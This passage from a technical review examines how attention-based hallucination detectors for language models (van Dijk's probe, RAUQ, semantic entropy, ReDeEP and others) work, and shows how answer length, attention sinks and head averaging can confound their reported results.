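Van Dijk's reasoning allows errors to come with either diffuse attention, which could mean that the model has not located the relevant text, or concentrated attention, which could mean that it gives too much weight to a misleading token. The detector averages each head's divergence over the answer tokens and passes the averages to a logistic regression. The regression learns a sign for each head from labeled answers, so the direction doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

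Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, this probe reached AUROCs of 0.835 to 0.846 on TriviaQA, whose questions the models answered from memory, and 0.891 to 0.906 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. On HotpotQA, where the prompt includes passages, it reached 0.778 to 0.804. A fitted probe can therefore use attention to detect errors made without a passage at least as well as errors made with one, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

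The TruthfulQA result may be inflated. The model had to reply with a single letter, and van Dijk counted any reply without a letter as wrong, so the probe may partly detect failures to follow the format.

For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, van Dijk also trained the probe on different parts of the text. The AUROC was 0.87 with answer tokens alone, 0.77 with prompt tokens alone, and 0.82 with both. The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so the prompt-only score can't reflect what went wrong in the answer. This suggests that much of the signal concerns which questions are hard for the model.

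To see whether errors came with diffuse or concentrated attention, van Dijk compared the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence in correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect answers had higher values at all three, with the largest gap at the 99th, so their most concentrated attention was more concentrated than that of correct answers.

Van Dijk also reports that high divergence occurs mainly on names and numbers, but the evidence is weak. Names made up 67% of the generated words in this analysis (961 of 1,445) and 73% of the top 1% by divergence (about 11 of 15). Only five words were numbers, and none of them was in the top 1%. The analysis also pools correct and incorrect answers, so it can't show that errors come with concentrated attention on names.

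Van Dijk concludes that no simple rule, such as treating high divergence in a particular head as a sign of error, captures the signal, and leaves developing a method that needs no probe to future work.

### Diffuse attention in two models out of four

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, where attention was more diffuse in hallucinated answers. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B showed little or no difference in attention entropy. In most of their heads, tokens attended more to themselves when the answer was hallucinated, especially in later layers. In LLaMA and Mistral, this difference was mostly reversed.

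Neither benchmark supplies a document, so the results concern closed-book factual errors. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and NQ-Open has 3,610 real Google queries. GPT-4 labeled the models' responses using each benchmark's reference answers. The prompts contained only the question and the instructions, though Jalilifard and colleagues interpret the results as a failure to integrate context from the prompt. They acknowledge that their method can't separate such a failure from missing knowledge or attention sinks.

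### Studies that supply a source

Some retrieval systems search a knowledge graph and give the model a list of short facts, such as a film, the relation "release year" and the year. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, measured how much of the attention goes to the facts on the shortest path between the question and the right answer. Their Path Reliance Degree is the share of attention on those facts minus the share on everything else, averaged over all layers, heads and answer tokens. If the path's average share is $s$, then

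$$\text{PRD} = s - (1-s) = 2s - 1$$

so the measure is a context share for one part of the source.

On 5,000 questions about movies, Llama-2-7B relied slightly more on the path when it hallucinated, by 0.18 standard deviations. Used alone, path reliance gave an AUROC of 0.55 for Llama-2-7B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, both close to chance.

In Li and colleagues' study, each question needed only one fact, and that fact was the shortest path to the right answer. The higher path reliance of hallucinated answers therefore means they came with slightly more attention to the correct evidence. This looks more like content misuse than like attention collapsing onto a shortcut, which is how Li and colleagues describe it. Finding the path also requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could compute the score when the answer is unknown.

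The direction of the link between path reliance and errors also depended on how closely the model's hidden states resembled the retrieved facts. Answers with high path reliance were wrong more often than those with low reliance when the resemblance was strong (9.5% against 5.0%), but less often when it was weak (10.9% against 22.2%).

Ogasa and Arase use two kinds of entropy to find hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth. Outgoing entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and incoming entropy measures how evenly later tokens attend to it. They assume that attention becomes unbalanced during hallucination, but in their example, the hallucinated word "fifty" has high incoming entropy. A trained classifier learns how to use each head, and they don't report whether hallucinated tokens have higher or lower entropy overall. On summaries, adding the two entropies to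 a feature for average incoming attention raised the F1 score from 40.5% to 42.7%.

Their outgoing entropy covers only the attention weights on the answer's tokens, and the formula doesn't rescale those weights to sum to 1. If a head spreads a total weight $r$ evenly over $k$ answer tokens, the entropy divided by its maximum, $\ln k$, is $r(\ln k - \ln r)/\ln k$. With 20 tokens, this is 0.18 when $r$ is 0.1 and 0.52 when $r$ is 0.4. A head that moves attention from the document to the answer can therefore appear more diffuse even if its spread within the answer stays the same.

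Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, found higher entropy in hallucinated outputs, although they had expected that low entropy might accompany hallucination. The difference was clear on HaluEval and smaller on CNN/DailyMail summaries. For Llama-2-7B, a classifier trained on entropy alone was 60% accurate on HaluEval and 61% accurate on CNN/DailyMail. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it was 51% or 52% accurate.

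### The conflict in one table

| Study | Task | Document | Tokens measured | Heads | Attention when the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Translation | Source sentence | All output tokens | Averaged | Concentrated, in detached translations |
| Aiersilan | Questions (HaluEval-QA) | Passage | Last answer token | Averaged | Diffuse |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions and summaries | Article for summaries, apparently none for questions | Output tokens | Separate and averaged | Diffuse |
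| Li and colleagues | Questions about movies | Retrieved facts | Answer tokens | Averaged | Slightly more on the correct fact |
| Ogasa and Arase | Questions, summaries, descriptions of data | Yes | Each answer token | Separate | No overall direction reported |
| van Dijk | Questions and arithmetic | Only for HotpotQA | Answer tokens | Separate | More extreme concentration |
| Jalilifard and colleagues, LLaMA and Mistral | Questions | None | Whole attention map | Separate and averaged | Diffuse |
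| Jalilifard and colleagues, Phi-4 and Qwen3 | Questions | None | Whole attention map | Separate and averaged | Little difference in entropy, more self-attention |

Dividing errors into contextual hallucinations and closed-book errors can't explain the conflict by itself. Among the studies that supply a source, errors come with diffuse attention in one and concentrated attention in another. The studies that mostly or entirely omit a document conflict in the same way. A finer division might still help, since a translation model whose attention is stuck on the end marker errs differently from a chatbot that gets a date wrong without a document.

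### How length can produce both directions

Entropy and divergence from an even spread can give opposite results on the same attention weights if wrong answers are longer. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly over 10 of 40 readable tokens at the end of a right answer, and over 12 of 60 at the end of a wrong one. The entropy rises from 2.30 to 2.48 nats, so attention looks more diffuse, but the divergence also rises, from 1.39 to 1.61 nats, which makes attention look more concentrated. Both results are correct, because the head attends to more tokens but to a smaller fraction of the text.

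Because $D = \ln T - H$, divergence rises with length whenever entropy rises by less than $\ln T$ does. Attention then looks more diffuse when measured by entropy but more concentrated when measured by divergence.

The measure that Jalilifard and colleagues describe makes this worse. They treat a head's whole attention map as one distribution over pairs of tokens and take its entropy. In a text of $n$ tokens, the weights from each token sum to 1, so dividing the whole map by $n$ turns it into a single distribution. Its entropy is

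$$J = \ln n + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the attention from token $i$. If the text becomes 20% longer while the average entropy stays the same, $J$ rises by 0.18 nats. Van Dijk's divergence rises by the same amount under the same conditions. But a high $J$ counts as diffuse attention, while a high divergence counts as concentrated attention. Longer wrong answers could therefore produce both published results without any difference in how the heads behave.

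Wrong answers were longer in van Dijk's data. Van Dijk used answer length alone to identify correct answers on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.36. Van Dijk regards such values as near chance or weakly reversed, but reversing the score gives 0.64, about what entropy achieved on several of Aiersilan's datasets. Length can't explain the whole probe result of 0.835, but it could explain the direction of the link between attention and errors, which van Dijk didn't test on answers of equal length.

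Jalilifard and colleagues don't report checking for an effect of answer length, but one odd result suggests that length matters. They also treat attention as a network and compute its curvature, which is low when information has to pass through a bottleneck. Hallucinated answers from LLaMA had more diffuse attention and lower curvature, although by their reasoning more diffuse attention should reduce the bottleneck penalty and so raise curvature. Longer answers would explain both findings, because each extra token adds terms to the penalty and raises the maximum entropy.

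Wang and colleagues give a more direct example of the effect of context length. When HaluEval prompts included retrieved text containing the answer, entropy was higher, even among correct responses. They attribute this to attention reaching a wider set of relevant tokens, but a longer prompt also raises the maximum entropy. A threshold set on prompts without documents would therefore produce more false alarms once a search system adds passages.

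Length is the best-supported explanation for the conflict, but it doesn't account for every difference. The true and false versions of Aiersilan's synthetic facts are almost equal in length, yet all three models tended to have higher entropy on the false ones at their best-scoring layer, most clearly Mistral-7B. This favors diffuse attention as the warning sign, but the evidence covers only very simple sentences.

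### Attention sinks

Because sinks lower entropy, a change in a sink's weight can look like a change in focus. If the start marker's weight in the six-token example falls from 0.75 to 0.70, entropy rises from 0.96 to 1.09 nats and the head looks more diffuse, even though the remaining attention is divided among the other tokens in the same proportions.

Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucination accompanies a shift from attention spread over the input to attention concentrated on sinks. Their detector, a logistic regression on the largest sink scores in each head, doesn't assume this direction, because each fitted weight can be positive or negative. The tokens with the highest scores were mostly special tokens, spaces and punctuation in both correct and hallucinated answers, so the presence of a sink doesn't indicate hallucination.

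One simpler score in their experiments does seem to be consistently lower for hallucinated text. It is the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself, and earlier work had found the same pattern. Without a trained classifier, it reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77 across all 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets. Sinks could contribute to the lower values, because weight on a sink leaves less for the current token. Length could also contribute, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives token $i$ a self-attention of $1/i$, which shrinks as the text grows. The pattern may not hold for every model, since Jalilifard and colleagues found higher self-attention in hallucinated answers from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B.

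None of the studies in the table reports whether its result keeps the same direction when the sink is removed and the other weights are rescaled. If the attention weights were saved, this test would need no new labels or model runs.

### Averages over heads

Averaging over heads of opposite sign, described earlier, may also explain the disagreement. Suppose that when an answer is wrong, entropy rises by 0.05 nats in 20 of a layer's 32 heads and falls by 0.10 nats in the other 12. The layer's average then falls by about 0.006 nats. If 22 heads rise and 10 fall by the same amounts, the average rises by about 0.003 nats. Two models with very similar heads could therefore show opposite changes in their layer averages.

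Averaging can also hide a strong signal in a single head. In an example from *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), one head gave much less attention to the preceding token when the model wrote a wrong word, while most other heads barely changed. Averaging over 32 heads would shrink that difference to about 1/32 of its size.

However, averaging doesn't explain the contrast between LLaMA and Phi-4. Jalilifard and colleagues compared layer averages and also tested each head separately. Entropy differed in most LLaMA heads but hardly differed in most Phi-4 heads, so Phi-4's flat average isn't the result of large changes cancelling out.

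### Averages and extremes within an answer

Attention could also be more diffuse on most words of a wrong answer and more concentrated on a few. For example, a right answer might have ten tokens with a divergence of 1.5 each, and a wrong answer nine tokens at 1.2 and one at 3.0. The wrong answer has a lower average, 1.38, but a higher maximum. Here, van Dijk's comparison of extremes would show more concentrated attention in the wrong answer, while a comparison of averages would show more diffuse attention.

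Van Dijk's own results only partly support the idea that extreme values carry most of the signal. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.795 when it used each head's maximum over the answer instead of its average. Van Dijk takes this to mean that the signal comes from consistently diffuse attention and not from isolated spikes, but elsewhere says that the difference between correct and incorrect answers comes mainly from extreme values. The two statements describe different analyses, and extreme values can differ between groups of answers without being the best way to classify a single answer.

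An answer's most extreme attention values also depend on its length. The TriviaQA answers had at most 32 tokens, so if van Dijk took the percentiles over tokens, the 99th percentile is close to the maximum. If each token independently has a 5% chance of very concentrated attention, a three-token answer has a 14% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 15-token answer has a 54% chance. If wrong answers are longer, they would therefore look more extreme even if their tokens behaved the same as those in right answers. Comparing the average and the maximum among answers of the same length would show whether diffuse and concentrated attention occur together in wrong answers.

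## Attention to the input compared with repeated sampling on two kinds of hallucination

Hajji and colleagues tested the same detectors on contextual hallucinations and closed-book factual errors, using six models. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, did best on the closed-book errors but poorly on the contextual ones, a finding other studies support. Scores that include the model's attention to its input did better on the contextual ones. It is doubtful that attention explains this result, because the formula for these scores shrinks the attention term almost to zero, leaving a score that depends on token probabilities and answer length.

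### RAUQ

The attention scores are variants of RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), which *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* introduced. RAUQ uses the drop in some heads' attention to the preceding token, described earlier, and needs only one answer and no fitted classifier.

RAUQ first chooses one head in each layer, the one whose attention to the preceding token is highest on average over the answer. It then gives every token a confidence. For the first token, this is the probability $p_1$ that the model assigned to it. For each later token, RAUQ blends the token's own probability with the confidence of the token before it, multiplied by the chosen head's attention $a_t$ to that token:

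$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

The blending weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The carried term is there because a model can be very sure of a word that merely follows from an earlier mistake. The uncertainty of a layer is the average negative logarithm of the confidences over the $N$ tokens of the answer:

$$u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln c_t$$

RAUQ's final score is the highest $u$ among the layers in the middle third of the model.

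For example, suppose each token of a three-token answer has a probability of 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the chosen head puts half its attention on the preceding token. The confidences are 0.9, 0.68 and 0.62, and the score is 0.33. If the head's attention to the preceding token falls to 0.1 at the third token, that token's confidence drops to 0.48 and the score rises to 0.41.

With $\alpha = 1$, the score does not depend on attention and equals the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. RAUQ uses $\alpha = 0.2$ for base models. For instruction-tuned models, it uses 0.9 and replaces $p_t$ with a signal based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The value 0.2 was chosen using one model and a small set of examples from outside the test data, so RAUQ needs no training, but its settings depend partly on labels.

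Attention alone does not explain RAUQ's results. Performance here is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers helps no more than discarding random ones, and 1 if it helps as much as possible. With Llama-3.1 8B, an older score built only from attention weights averaged 0.07 over 12 datasets. Limiting that score to answer tokens and to RAUQ's chosen heads raised the average to 0.14, while RAUQ reached 0.41. Attention does seem to help when combined with probabilities, since RAUQ often did substantially worse without the attention term.

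### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute the measure in three steps. First, the model answers the same prompt several times, usually ten, with random sampling. Next, another language model groups the answers that entail each other in both directions, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals $P_k$ so that they sum to 1, and takes their entropy:

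$$SE = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$$

A simpler version uses the proportion of answers in each group as $P_k$. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They say the measure does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

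Farquhar and colleagues gave the models all of those questions without their passages, because the models were too accurate with the passages for a meaningful study of arbitrary errors. They also left out the unanswerable questions in version 2 of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, reasoning that these questions deliberately induce mistakes and so the resulting errors are not arbitrary. Their results therefore support semantic entropy as a detector of closed-book factual errors but provide little evidence about how well it detects contextual hallucination.

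Sampling is also much slower than reading attention weights. In the runtime tests in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, semantic entropy raised the average time per answer by 450%, from 1.16 to 6.40 seconds, while RAUQ raised it by 0.3%.

### One experiment on both kinds of error

Hajji and colleagues took two sets of closed-book prompts from Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark. For contextual hallucinations, they used the unanswerable SQuAD questions and two parts of the FaithEval benchmark (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024).

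| Dataset | Kind of error | Prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | Closed-book | Question about a fact in Wikipedia | The fact |
| Nonexistent entities | Closed-book | Request for details about something invented | Admitting ignorance |
| SQuAD-v2, unanswerable | Contextual | Question and a passage that lacks the answer | Saying that the passage doesn't answer it |
| FaithEval, counterfactual | Contextual | Science question and a passage that contradicts a well-known fact | The passage's version |
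| FaithEval, inconsistent | Contextual | Question and two passages that support different answers | Pointing out the conflict |

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo, Falcon-10B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model gave one answer at a low temperature, which makes sampling nearly deterministic, and ten at a high temperature for the sampling methods. AlignScore, a model trained to rate how well two texts agree, compared the low-temperature answer with the reference. Hajji and colleagues manually marked the answers about nonexistent entities.

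They kept RAUQ's blending formula but tried other definitions of $a_t$. The main variant uses the mean attention over the $m$ tokens of the input, where $A_{t,j}$ is the attention from answer token $t$ to input token $j$:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{t,j}$$

A second variant averages over all earlier tokens, including those of the answer. Both variants can also average over a layer's heads instead of choosing one. Another version, attention rollout, multiplies the attention maps of successive layers to trace attention back to the input.

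Semantic entropy had the best results on the closed-book datasets and was among the weak methods on the contextual ones, where the variants that average over the input or all earlier tokens did best. For one model and dataset, Qwen-2.5-7B on the inconsistent part of FaithEval, Hajji and colleagues list the AUROCs:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| EigenScore | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
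| Average entropy of next-token probabilities | 0.510 |
| RAUQ | 0.709 |
| RAUQ with mean attention to the input | 0.722 |
| RAUQ with mean attention to all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

The methods scored much closer together on all datasets combined, which also included three common question-answering sets. Semantic entropy scored between 0.75 and 0.80 depending on the model, and plain RAUQ between 0.77 and 0.80.

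### Repeating the same unfaithful answer

Semantic entropy depends on how a model's answers divide into groups, but not on what the answers in each group mean. In the earlier example of a passage that dates Google's founding to 2001, one model might answer 1998 with 95% probability and 2001 with 5%, and another might have these probabilities reversed. The semantic entropy is 0.20 nats for both, although the first model is usually unfaithful to the passage and the second is usually faithful. The first model would have a 60% chance of giving the unfaithful answer in all ten samples.

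A passage can make such errors more likely because it is the same in every sample. A model that strongly favors what it learned in training may override the passage each time. Ming and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly from memory, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when the passage contradicted a well-known fact. Choosing tokens with some randomness, instead of always taking the most likely one, improved accuracy only marginally for all the models they tested.

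Two conflicting passages can also produce a stable answer. A model that always takes its answer from the first passage would have a semantic entropy of 0. If it chose between the passages at random, the entropy would be about 0.69 nats, and the method could detect the problem. When the prompt told models to report conflicts, Phi-3 models did so in 5.8% of cases on average and GPT-4 models in 89%.

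Closed-book errors can be consistent as well. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied trivia and science questions that four models answered from memory. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples.

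Part of that gap follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has almost no entropy. Tan and colleagues also found that as models grow, self-consistent errors stay about as common or become slightly more so, while other errors become much rarer. The closed-book errors that remain in larger models may therefore be harder to detect with semantic entropy.

Hajji and colleagues may thus have found this contrast because contextual hallucinations were more often consistent across samples than closed-book errors were. This would explain the result without assuming that a passage makes sampling useless. Comparing consistent and inconsistent errors within each dataset could test this explanation.

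### The input-averaged score without attention

A head's attention weights on the input sum to at most 1, so their mean over $m$ input tokens is at most $1/m$. With a 300-token input and a blending weight of 0.5, the carried term in RAUQ's formula is at most 0.0017. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the other term is 0.45. Every token after the first therefore has a confidence of almost exactly $\alpha p_t$.

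The first token is different, because RAUQ sets its confidence to $p_1$, without multiplying by $\alpha$. Substituting these values into the formula for $u$ gives

$$u \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t + \frac{N-1}{N}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first part is the log-perplexity. The second part depends only on the answer's length and is 0 for one token, half of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for two tokens, and close to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for long answers.

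The table shows the scores when every token has a probability of 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. For plain RAUQ, the chosen head puts half its attention on the preceding token.

| Answer length | Log-perplexity | Plain RAUQ | RAUQ with mean attention to a 300-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 tokens | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 5 tokens | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 20 tokens | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

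The model assigns the same probability to every token in all four answers, yet the input-averaged score is six times as high for five tokens as for one. A one-token answer would need a probability of about 0.52 to match the five-token score. Plain RAUQ scores also rise with answer length, but less.

Attention to the input has little effect by comparison. Lowering the share of a head's attention on the input from 0.8 to 0.2 at the second token raises that token's negative log-confidence by only 0.002. The carried term would exceed the token's own term only if the token's probability were below about 0.3%, which should be rare in answers generated at a low temperature. Attention could also reorder answers whose scores are otherwise almost tied.

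Hajji and colleagues don't state the confidence of the first token in their formula, but their results suggest they followed the original method. If they had also multiplied $p_1$ by $\alpha$, the second part of the score would be $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for every answer. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC would be almost the same as perplexity's 0.504. If the implementation matches the published formulas, the reported 0.722 must therefore come mostly from the length term.

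The variant that averages over all earlier tokens contains almost no information about whether the model used the document. A head's weights on those tokens always sum to 1, apart from any weight on the current token, so their mean is close to $1/(m+t-1)$ however the head distributes them. Yet this variant matched the input variant's AUROC to four decimal places, at 0.7222. Hajji and colleagues attribute the match to generally low attention values and suggest merging the two variants. Those low values also mean that neither variant can show that attention to the input accounts for the detection performance.

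The results vary with how the method combines heads, which doesn't fit this account. With a shared blending weight, the choice should hardly matter, because the $1/m$ limit applies in every case. But the AUROC was 0.722 with a chosen head, 0.703 with averaged heads and 0.682 with rollout for all earlier tokens. Different blending weights could explain the differences, but Hajji and colleagues don't list the weights they used. Code that departs from the formulas could also explain them.

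### Answer length and tuning

A score that rises with answer length could do well on the inconsistent part of FaithEval because wrong answers there can be longer than correct ones. Under Ming and colleagues' default prompt, the model should answer "conflict" if the passages disagree. A wrong answer is typically one of the conflicting answers, such as the name of the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*, and many names and phrases take more tokens than "conflict". Hajji and colleagues don't give their prompt, so their correct answers may have been longer than that one word.

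They also report no baseline that uses only answer length. In the closed-book tests of *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers had mean AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71 for the two models, close to the 0.77 and 0.73 of semantic entropy.

The grading method could also falsely favor scores that depend on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that the AUROC is biased if an uncertainty score and the grader's errors both depend on the same factor, such as length. For example, a grader that tends to mark long answers as wrong makes any score that rises with length look better than it is.

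However, Santilli and colleagues found no such bias in AlignScore when they compared it with human judgments, and answer length was the worst predictor of errors when AlignScore or a language model graded the answers. Biased grading is therefore unlikely to explain the result of Hajji and colleagues, but right and wrong answers may still differ in length on FaithEval, which Santilli and colleagues did not test.

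Hajji and colleagues tried nine values of the weight $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the highest AUROC on HalluLens, SQuAD-v2 and FaithEval, the same benchmarks they report results for. The largest possible length term, $\ln(1/\alpha)$, falls from 2.30 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$, so for the input-averaged score, tuning $\alpha$ mostly changes how much length counts. Perplexity and semantic entropy had no comparable setting fitted to the benchmarks.

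The input variant's lead over plain RAUQ is also small, at 0.013. If Hajji and colleagues used all of the roughly 1,500 questions in this part of FaithEval, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013. The standard error of the difference may be smaller, because both methods were tested on the same answers, but tuning could easily account for a gain of this size.

### Pooling datasets

For their overall results, Hajji and colleagues calculated one AUROC over all questions instead of averaging the AUROCs of separate datasets, to keep small benchmarks from counting too much. But a pooled AUROC can be high even if a score can't distinguish right from wrong answers within any dataset.

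Suppose 90% of the answers are wrong in one dataset and 10% in another of the same size. A detector gives every answer in the first dataset a higher score than any answer in the second, but orders the answers within each dataset at random. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one comes from the first dataset and the right one from the second 81% of the time, and the detector ranks them correctly. Another 18% of the time, both come from the same dataset, and the detector is right in half of those cases. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, although it is 0.5 within each dataset.

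Something similar may have happened with Mistral-7B. Hajji and colleagues found that a version of RAUQ gave low scores to answerable SQuAD questions, higher scores to unanswerable ones, and the highest to questions about nonexistent entities. AlignScore averaged 0.86 for the answerable questions and 0.27 for the unanswerable ones, so separating the two sets largely separates right answers from wrong ones. They note that the signal was less clear within the SQuAD data alone.

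Pooling datasets makes the overall comparison between RAUQ and semantic entropy harder to interpret, because datasets also differ in typical answer length, which affects the scores from RAUQ's variants. The 0.722 for Qwen comes from a single dataset, so pooling doesn't affect it.

An independent test of plain RAUQ on one dataset was less favorable. In *SIRIN*, a toolkit for detecting contextual hallucinations, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer a selection of SQuAD 2.0 questions using the accompanying passages. RAUQ scored 0.588, below the average entropy of the next-token probabilities (0.674) and Focus (0.640), an older method that also uses attention to carry uncertainty forward. A version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to check answers against the passage reached 0.870.

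### Testing attention to the input

Attention to the input would have a much larger effect if the formula used the context share itself, without dividing by $m$. The value of $a_t$ would stay between 0 and 1. In the example with $\alpha = 0.5$ and token probabilities of 0.9, a fall in the share from 0.8 to 0.2 at the second token would then raise that token's negative log-confidence by 0.41 instead of 0.002. The calculation would have to exclude the start marker, which is often an attention sink.

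The score would still partly depend on length, so the test also needs a control with $a_t$ set to 0 and the same blending weight. This control uses the token probabilities and the length term but no attention. Both versions should be scored separately on each dataset, with the weight chosen on other data. If attention to the input helps detect contextual hallucinations, the version with context share should outperform the control on the three contextual datasets, including among answers of equal length.

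## Choosing which attention heads to read

Averaging over a thousand heads can hide a signal that only a few carry, or cancel it when heads have opposite signs. RAUQ avoids this by using one head per layer. ReDeEP, TOHA and INTRYGUE instead search the whole model for useful heads, which are often ones that copy text from the document into the answer. These three detectors differ in what they compute from the heads and in how many labeled examples they need to find them.

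### ReDeEP: copying heads and stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how much a model uses the document and how much it uses what it learned in training. To measure use of the document, the paper examines copying heads, which make the model more likely to write whatever token they attend to.

A head's parameters show whether it copies. Multiplying the right matrices gives a table of how much attending to each token raises the score of every token in the vocabulary. Positive numbers on the diagonal mean that attending to a token raises that token's own score. Sun and colleagues rank heads using the sum of the diagonal, which equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues. This takes less compute than the older test it replaces, which counts the positive eigenvalues. Their ranking needs no labels, but as they describe it, it uses the absolute value of the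 sum, so a head that strongly *suppresses* the tokens it attends to could rank as high as one that copies them.

The *external context score* compares a generated token $t$ with the document tokens that a head $h$ attends to most. Let $I_{t,h}$ be the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights, and let $x_j$ be the vector that the model's last layer produces for token $j$. The score is a cosine similarity:

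$$E_{t,h} = \cos\Big(x_t,\ \frac{1}{|I_{t,h}|}\sum_{j\in I_{t,h}} x_j\Big)$$

Attention only selects the tokens here, so heads with context shares of 0.9 and 0.01 get the same score if they rank the document tokens in the same order. This makes sense because low attention to the right text can't have been the main problem in the hallucinations Sun and colleagues examined. In 77.5% of them, GPT-4o judged that the most-attended passage was the one that exposed the error.

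The *parametric knowledge score* concerns the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately and that researchers regard as the main store of learned facts. Sun and colleagues convert the model's internal vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, once before the feed-forward network of layer $l$ and once after it. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

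$$P_{t,l} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q^{\text{before}}_{t,l},\ q^{\text{after}}_{t,l}\big)$$

Suppose the passage dates Google's founding to 2001, and a feed-forward network shifts the probabilities from 0.7 for "2001" and 0.3 for "1998" to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.13. The measure is symmetric, so the reverse shift, toward the passage's date, also scores 0.13. The score therefore measures how much a layer changed the prediction, but not whether the change led away from the document.

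ReDeEP subtracts one score from the other and averages over the $n$ tokens of the response, where $F$ is a set of feed-forward layers and $A$ a set of copying heads:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\alpha\sum_{l\in F}P_{t,l}\;-\;\beta\sum_{h\in A}E_{t,h}\Big)$$

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on faithful responses than on hallucinated ones, so opposite signs are hardly a problem for this score. This agreement also suggests that the score depends more on how closely the response resembles the document than on which head selects the tokens. However, heads with a larger gap between the two averages tended to be copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41.

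Sun and colleagues used labeled validation data to choose the number of heads, the number of feed-forward layers and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The chosen values follow no obvious pattern. On RAGTruth, the version that scores single tokens uses 1 head and 10 layers for Llama-2-7B, but 3 heads and 30 of the 32 layers for Llama-3-8B. On Dolly, another dataset with supplied documents, it uses 1 head and 1 layer for Llama-3-8B.

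A second version works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the response, it finds the document chunk that a head attends to most and uses a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to compare the two. The table shows AUROCs on RAGTruth.

| Model | Context score only, tokens | Parametric score only, tokens | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
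| Llama-2-7B | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

ReDeEP leads the next-best method, which varies by model, by 0.015 to 0.043. For Llama-2-7B that method is RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o-mini to check each claim against the document, and for the other two models it is a classifier trained on hidden states. The context score contributes most to detection on RAGTruth, though on Dolly the parametric score alone was sometimes better.

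None of the baselines measures the similarity between response and document without using attention, so it's unclear how much the heads contribute, especially in the chunk version. Four baselines, including perplexity, also have the same scores to four decimal places for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on both datasets. This appears to be an error, because the two models wrote different responses.

Two later detectors build on ReDeEP. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces both scores with semantic entropy estimates from trained probes and reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10%. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on the two scores from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. It uses all heads because it found no link between copying heads and the context score in that model.

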